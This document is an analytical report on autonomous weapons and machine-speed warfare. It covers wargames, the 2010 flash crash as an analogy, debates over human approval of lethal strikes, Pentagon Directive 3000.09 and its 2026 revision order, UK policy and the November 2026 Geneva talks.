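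In 2020 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published the results of a wargame in which every side had autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, the lead researcher, describes the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it. The researchers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could cause escalation at machine speed.

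Players could set how autonomous their systems were, and according to RAND they used different settings to signal resolve and commitment. A government might therefore stop requiring human approval even when there is time for it, just as it might move an aircraft carrier closer to a crisis to show resolve. Its rival could mistake the signal for preparation to attack.

The fighting in the game killed people, although the researchers had speculated beforehand that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much. Wong recalls that it was "a different game" after the deaths. She says the machines escalated in ways that people didn't expect and couldn't manage. The researchers concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. They also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. For example,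 if a ship withdraws to avoid a fight, a commander may recognise why, but software may register only the change of course.

One game can show that such escalation is conceivable, but not how likely it is. People also have to decide how the imaginary machines behave in a tabletop exercise. Because every side started with autonomous systems, the game didn't test whether one side's adoption of them forces the others to follow. RAND's researchers call their work exploratory and recommend games with other scenarios.

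CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled test from early 2023. Players with at least ten years' experience in national security went through simulated crises, and the organisers randomly varied how much the players knew about a rival's use of AI. Comparing the groups can show whether that knowledge changes players' decisions, which a single game can't do. But the experiment didn't vary whether people approved each attack, so it didn't test the effect of removing that approval.

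A third game, held in 2024, was set during a 2030 crisis in which an American carrier group supported the Philippines against China, Breaking Defense reported. Both sides had large forces of uncrewed aircraft, ships and small submarines. Afterwards, the organisers recommended safety rules for these craft.

### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Writers on machine-speed war often compare it to the "flash crash", in which American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The main indices were already down more than 4% that day when they fell another 5–6%, according to the official summary reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

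Staff at the two American market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, traced the crash largely to one investment firm's sale of 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The commissions themselves took no position on the staff's findings. The firm's program aimed to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, without regard to price or time, according to the findings quoted by Drum (2010).

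That rule caused trouble when other firms' programs began buying the contracts and quickly reselling them to each other. This raised the volume, so the selling program sped up, even though few traders wanted to keep what they bought. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, for example, a 9% rule increases sales from 900 a minute to 9,000. At the worst point, about 27,000 contracts changed hands in some 15 seconds, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

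The program was not the only cause. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton 2010, in *Crash Cart*), because bad economic news from Europe had already made traders nervous and buyers scarce.

At 2:45:28 pm, the futures exchange's computers automatically stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to recover. The original program kept selling until 2:51, FOW reports. The pause worked because it gave buyers a chance to return, and nobody had to find and switch off the program.

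An exchange can stop all traders at the same moment because every order passes through its computers. Nobody falls behind by pausing, since competitors have to pause too. American stock exchanges now also halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. After the 2010 crash, exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

In war, the two sides' actions don't pass through any common system. The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it can't disconnect anyone's missiles. An armed force could program its own weapons to pause after a certain number of shots, but pausing alone would incur the loss *l*. No one can cancel a strike that has killed people. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on a Cold War agreement about incidents at sea, through which armed forces would share information about their autonomous systems. The agreement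 might help them explain an accident afterwards, but it couldn't stop a fast exchange already under way.

Financial markets are nonetheless good evidence that competition can lead organizations to stop requiring human approval. A firm that needed a person to approve every trade could not compete in high-speed trading, and after the crash regulators added automatic safeguards instead of restoring human approval. But these firms profit from being milliseconds ahead thousands of times a day, and few military missions work that way.

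### Judgement, deterrence and a wrong picture

Critics of the race for speed argue that it neglects how people use the time they have to decide. In the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, Ved Shinde writes that people can see a conflict from their opponent's side and step back when they grasp the consequences. He considers this ability essential to deterrence and believes machines lack it.

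Shinde retells a thought experiment by Horowitz in which the American ships blockading Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis carried weapons that automatically fired at any Soviet ship crossing the blockade line. If the Soviets had known this, they would have been responsible for starting a fight, which might have deterred them. But the Americans would have had to prove that the weapons were automatic, and the Soviets might have suspected a bluff.

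The Cuban missile crisis suggests another drawback of automating the decision to fire. President Kennedy and his advisers deliberated for most of a week before announcing the blockade. Soon after it began, the Navy let the Soviet tanker Bucharest through because it evidently carried only oil. A weapon following a fixed rule might have sunk the tanker. A threat also deters only if the opponent has time to notice it, understand it and back down.

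In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues from his own mistake that more information doesn't remove the need for judgement. He recounts a 27-hour firefight in August 2009, during which radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were approaching. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

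He writes, "AI computes; it does not judge." He would welcome software that flags contradictions in the data, but he thinks a person must make lethal decisions in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, injured or planting a bomb.

A person approved the error in his example, so it doesn't show that human approval prevents errors. It does help show how speed could multiply them. Suppose a fault makes friendly vehicles look hostile for one minute. An officer who needs ten seconds per approval can approve at most six wrong shots in that time, while software that fires twice a second could take 120.

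Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. The record of air defence only partly supports this, because the Patriot shootdowns show that a machine can misidentify aircraft in a fairly empty sky, particularly when friendly aircraft are present.

### A slow person in a fast process

Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, think that keeping a person in a machine-speed system can make both perform worse. In their September 2026 War Room commentary, Hill and Gerras (2026) question people's advantage in making decisions and dispute the common assumption that a team of people and machines must outperform either alone because the two have different strengths.

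They compare the officer to a character in the sitcom *I Love Lucy* who has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt moves too fast, she hides the unwrapped chocolates in her clothes. Her supervisor sees none left over and orders the belt to go faster.

A backlog can build up quickly. Suppose an officer can review six recommendations a minute and seven arrive. After an hour, 60 are waiting, and each new one waits ten minutes for review. By then, the target may have moved, and any other machines that depend on the answer are working from outdated information.

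Hill and Gerras expect officers to cope in ways that weaken their own control. An officer might approve recommendations in bundles or accept them without checking. They might also change the settings without permission, perhaps letting the software decide more cases alone or show less information about each one. The backlog would disappear, but commanders might not realise that human control had been lost too.

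In one experiment, people judged job applicants as less human when told that an algorithm, rather than a human analyst, had selected them. If the same happens with targets, an officer might weigh the life of a person on a machine's list less carefully. Hiring is very different from combat, so the experiment is only a reason to test whether this happens.

Their account of how approval decays is convincing, and the Patriot crews and the Air Force's planning experiments support parts of it. But the argument applies where an enemy sets the pace, and their main wartime example is Lavender, which listed people rather than incoming missiles. The Israeli army could have slowed the process by adding reviewers or attacking fewer targets a day.

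It also doesn't establish that the machine would do better alone. Hill and Gerras suggest that an AI designed to limit harm to people might make more compassionate choices than a person using an AI designed only to advise, but they cite no test of this in combat. If officers approve shots without checking them, removing the officers saves time but leaves the machine's errors in place.

### A five-second minimum review

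Jacqueline Viteznik, an analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote the group's proposal for a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the resulting attack. Commanders could require longer reviews or waive the minimum when operationally necessary.

The lower end of her range comes from the studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars. The upper end comes from military research in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made it harder to tell friend from foe. But that research concerned old data, so an officer with a live display could take more than ten seconds to think without this problem.

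Waiting five seconds would often do little harm, since a fast boat at 40 knots travels only about 100 m in that time. The benefit depends on what the weapon does next. If it holds fire until the officer approves, the officer can take longer. If it fires unless the officer objects, five seconds is very short, and under the earlier assumptions about reaction times only 36% of intended vetoes would arrive in time. An officer who notices 80% of errors would therefore stop 29% of wrong shots.

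The proposed five-second minimum also wouldn't address the worst reported case of hurried approval, in which an Israeli officer spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets. For planned strikes, requiring reviewers to check specific facts would do more good than requiring them to spend a minimum amount of time.

Viteznik concedes that the delay would be a disadvantage if China or Russia attacked at machine speed. She replies that American systems already work with delays, such as when data arrives late. But if the first payoff table described the fight, commanders would have good reason to use the waiver often. The market's five-second pause doesn't support her case, because it stopped every trader at once, while her minimum delay would bind only American forces.

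### What China and Russia have done

The best public evidence that either country has removed human approval from attacks is the wreckage of Russian drones near Zaporizhzhia that apparently chose their own targets. It is weaker evidence of a race for speed, because a stationary target like a petrol station doesn't require a fast decision, and jamming is a more likely reason to remove the operator.

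Horowitz also discusses Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Vladimir Putin described in 2018. In theory, it could wait for years near an enemy coast. Experts disagree about how close it is to deployment. A weapon that travels without a crew can still need a person's order to attack.

Much of the evidence about China in these debates concerns ideas and investment. CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) notes that Chinese military academics had speculated about a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for humans to make the decisions. Academic speculation doesn't establish what Chinese commanders permit, and China could spend money on autonomous weapons while still requiring a person to approve each attack. China has publicly agreed with the United States that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

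An automatic gun on a Chinese or Russian warship would not show that a rival had forced that country to adopt it. Many navies have such guns because anti-ship missiles are so fast.

The Belfer Center contrasts the Pentagon's published policy on autonomous weapons with the secrecy of other countries' policies. American planners therefore have to guess at their rivals' rules, and may prefer to assume the worst. Chinese planners could also assume the worst after reading the Pentagon's prediction that AI will initiate actions under human monitoring. If each side's best choice is to copy the other, both could drop human approval because of what they suspected, even if neither had wanted to go first.

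## Rules for attacks too fast for human approval

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires human judgement over the use of every weapon. But it requires less scrutiny of weapons that defend against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to decide on each response. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012.

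### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning a person can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, but the directive sets no minimum for how long that person must have to intervene.

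Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on how armed forces intend to use it as well as on what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the Altius, an American drone that can find and track targets itself. Its maker's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether it attacks, which makes it semi-autonomous in practice. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radars and attacks them on its own, so it arguably meets the definition of an autonomous weapon.

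All these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define this phrase, and American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that it was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation. Just Security lists the time available among the relevant factors, so a short deadline can lower the level required even before any exemption applies. A commander might comply by exercising judgement only once, by switching on a weapon in a particular place.

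Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the 2023 revision, said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. Instead, it sets design rules and requires tests and reviews. For example, a weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions from an operator.

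### Which weapons need a senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces field them. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. Among other things, they check whether the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when a military need is urgent.

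A defensive weapon is exempt if it meets four conditions:

1. An operator supervises it and can stop it.
2. It selects and attacks materiel, meaning equipment.
3. It provides local defence against a time-critical attack or a saturation attack.
4. It protects an installation with people in it, or a ship, aircraft or vehicle with people aboard.

A short deadline alone doesn't exempt a weapon from the senior review. Suppose an officer has four minutes to hit a missile launcher before it drives away. A weapon that picked out the launcher by itself would still need the review, because it would not be providing local defence.

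The exemption covers only that review. An exempt weapon still needs realistic testing, a legal review and a design that leaves room for human judgement, and officials must record why they consider it exempt.

Two further exemptions don't depend on speed. One covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, where only equipment would be lost if the weapon fired too late. The other covers weapons, supervised or not, that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which seems to include jamming a drone's radio link.

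### The rules applied to three imagined weapons

| Weapon | Senior review? | A change that would reverse the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles unless a sailor stops it | No | The sailor can no longer stop it |
| A base defence that fires at incoming drones unless an operator stops it | No | It also attacks the people launching the drones |
| A drone that roams an area and attacks any tank it recognises | Yes | An operator selects a particular group of tanks first |

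The gun is the simplest case, because it defends a crew against something that arrives in seconds. The case is less clear if the gun also fires automatically at small boats. A boat that needs three minutes to reach the ship is hardly a time-critical threat, unless many come at once. A boat is also equipment that usually has people in it, and the directive doesn't say how to treat such a target.

The base defence qualifies even if its launchers are several kilometres away, because the directive allows for networked defences. It would not qualify if it guarded an unstaffed fuel depot. Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of September 2026 speeds up approval of such equipment but does not change the rules on its use.

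The roaming drone needs senior review even if an operator watches its video and can call off each attack, because it isn't defending anything nearby. If an operator selects a particular formation of tanks, the drone counts as semi-autonomous and needs no such review. Just Security describes a case in which this distinction could be hard to maintain. A scout spots the formation, but the tanks scatter before a swarm of drones arrives 20 minutes later. At 30 km/h, a tank could be anywhere within 10 km of where it was spotted, an area of about 314 square kilometres. Drones that searched the whole area would in effect be hunting for any tank, although an operator had approved attacking only one group.

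The directive does cover software updates that turn one kind of weapon into another. If an update let a semi-autonomous drone search for its own targets, the drone would count as a new autonomous weapon and need the senior review.

A weakness of the exemption for defences is that it depends on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon. A new weapon with Patriot's automatic mode would probably be exempt, since the Army intended that mode for use against ballistic missiles and operators could abort a shot. Yet Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and senior reviewers have to consider that kind of risk to non-targets. Ordinary testing might not make up for the missing review, since tests before the war had revealed Patriot's misclassifications and the shootdowns still happened.

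### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year after that. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

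The memorandum also requires AI to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action, which an operator could do after an attack as well as before one. It says America's competitors use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, but it doesn't mention human judgement over the use of force. The Pentagon could therefore keep the present exemptions, narrow them or extend them to attack weapons.

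A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, sent Hegseth six questions about the revision and asked for answers by 26 June. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether the Pentagon had assessed the risk of deliberate manipulation. An enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into attacking local people or allied troops. The host country might then close its airspace or bases to American forces, including the base the weapon was defending.

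Gallego had received no reply by the following week, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This seems to conflict with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, unless "in the loop" includes a person who only switched the weapon on. Horowitz told NOTUS he was not especially worried about the revision, because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress could make a difference by writing the human role into law.

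As far as public sources show, the Pentagon had not published a revised directive by early December, three months after the deadline. It may have issued one privately, since it approved its new targeting instructions in April without announcing them. The 2023 directive is therefore the latest public text.

Autonomous Warfare Command, which will supply many of these weapons, should reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027, according to a Pentagon memo of 30 November described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

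### What Congress has considered

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed its own rules in its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds more specific requirements, Liang reports. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end an attack and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would keep a central record of failures and near misses. A separate provision would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

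These requirements would allow fast defences because they call for supervision and a way to intervene, but not for approval of each shot. A ship's gun would meet them if sailors could monitor it and switch it off. The requirements could restrict roaming attack drones more than the present directive does. If jamming cut a drone's link, nobody could supervise it or end its attack, so a literal reading would rule out the drones that armed forces most want for heavily jammed areas. The bill would also put the existing senior review into law.

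Keeping records of targeting data and near misses would fill a gap, since none of the data recorders in the Patriot battalion was working when it shot down the F/A-18. But the draft relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that weapons work against enemies who adapt, and this year's budget request cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House Armed Services Committee approved a shorter version on 5 June. That version would tell the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but would leave more of the decisions to the Pentagon. In the summer, Liang was unsure whether the Senate's rules would become law.

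### Britain's exception

Britain's policy, published in June 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Officers had little guidance on what this meant in practice. Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022) records that the Ministry of Defence was asked that September how it planned to explain the phrase to those who had to judge particular weapons and uses.

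The phrase also shapes what Britain counts as an autonomous weapon. In 2024, the government told the United Nations that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. It defined them as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. Under this definition, a gun that selects and shoots down missiles on its own isn't fully autonomous as long as people have chosen suitable limits for it, though it is a supervised autonomous weapon under the American definition.

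In May 2026, Al Carns, then armed forces minister, suggested that the exception might have to grow. He said he still wanted a human in the loop, but that armed forces had to be able to do without one when necessary (Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*). His reason was that adversaries would not care about keeping one. That reasoning would apply to attacks with no short deadline as well as to missile defence. Carns maintained that his view was consistent with existing policy.

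On 7 May, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility accidentally hit one in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military was also discussing whether the drones, confused by jamming, had locked onto the wrong facility by themselves. Nobody has confirmed that theory, but under either explanation, a person able to check the target just before impact could have stopped the attack.

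The passages on autonomy, digital targeting and AI in Britain's *Defence Investment Plan*, published on 30 June 2026, contain no line allowing weapons to choose targets without a human authorising each strike. MiGFlug's *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026), an aviation blog post, claims that the plan has such a line for some future weapons, but doesn't quote it.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) states that "Speed is decisive" and promises more than £5 billion for autonomous systems over four years, including up to 24 armed drones by 2030. The ministry says its new Uncrewed Systems Centre aims "to establish a regulatory pathway for defence innovation in this area". The ministry also promises "clear policy frameworks" for the responsible use of AI. Neither commitment settles whether a person must approve an attack. Keir Starmer's government,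 which published the plan, has since left office, so its successors will have to decide.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating another protocol. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible text but had not decided whether it should be legally binding.

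The conference ended in a compromise early on Saturday 21 November. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference's president told reporters that members settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The agreement places no new restriction on any weapon in the meantime.

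NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven states, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a binding treaty. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Some formal sessions had already been cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

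Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross considered the result a missed opportunity, Anews reported.

### Whether a treaty would allow fast defences

Leading supporters of a treaty would ban only some weapons that fire without human approval. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people or have unpredictable effects, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would ban weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control. The United States and Russia have long argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. That law requires armed forces, whatever weapon they use, to distinguish civilians from combatants and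 take precautions to protect civilians.

The table applies each position to the ship's gun and the roaming drone. Some entries are inferences, because the governments and organisations haven't ruled on these examples.

| Position | Gun that fires at missiles | Drone that roams and attacks vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed without senior review | Allowed after senior review |
| Senate committee's draft | Allowed if sailors can supervise and stop it | Allowed only if an operator can supervise and stop it |
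| British policy of 2022 | Allowed with suitable limits | Depends on what ministers consider suitable |
| Red Cross | Probably allowed, with restrictions | Banned if unpredictable or aimed at people, otherwise restricted |
| Stop Killer Robots | Allowed if people can meaningfully control it | Banned if aimed at people or beyond such control |
| United States and Russia in Geneva | No new binding rule | No new binding rule |

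Navies could keep the gun under a treaty that counts choosing its mode and limits in advance as control. If the treaty instead required a realistic chance to stop each shot, the gun would not meet that requirement against a missile two seconds away. The treaty would also have to specify whether a weapon that attacks crewed boats or vehicles is targeting people.

Limits on when and where a weapon may fire automatically would help more than a treaty that allowed automatic fire only at missiles. Such a treaty would not have saved the aircraft that the Patriot system mistook for missiles in 2003. In 2021, the Red Cross recommended limits on the duration, area and scale of use, along with human supervision.

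InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the convention if consensus remains out of reach. Governments did this in 1997 to agree a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which the United States, Russia and China did not join. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would leave its members facing rivals that had accepted no limits. But if it allowed fast defences, members could keep their ship guns and base defences. They would mainly give up or restrict weapons that search for people and vehicles to attack, and for most of those targets a person has enough time to decide whether to attack.
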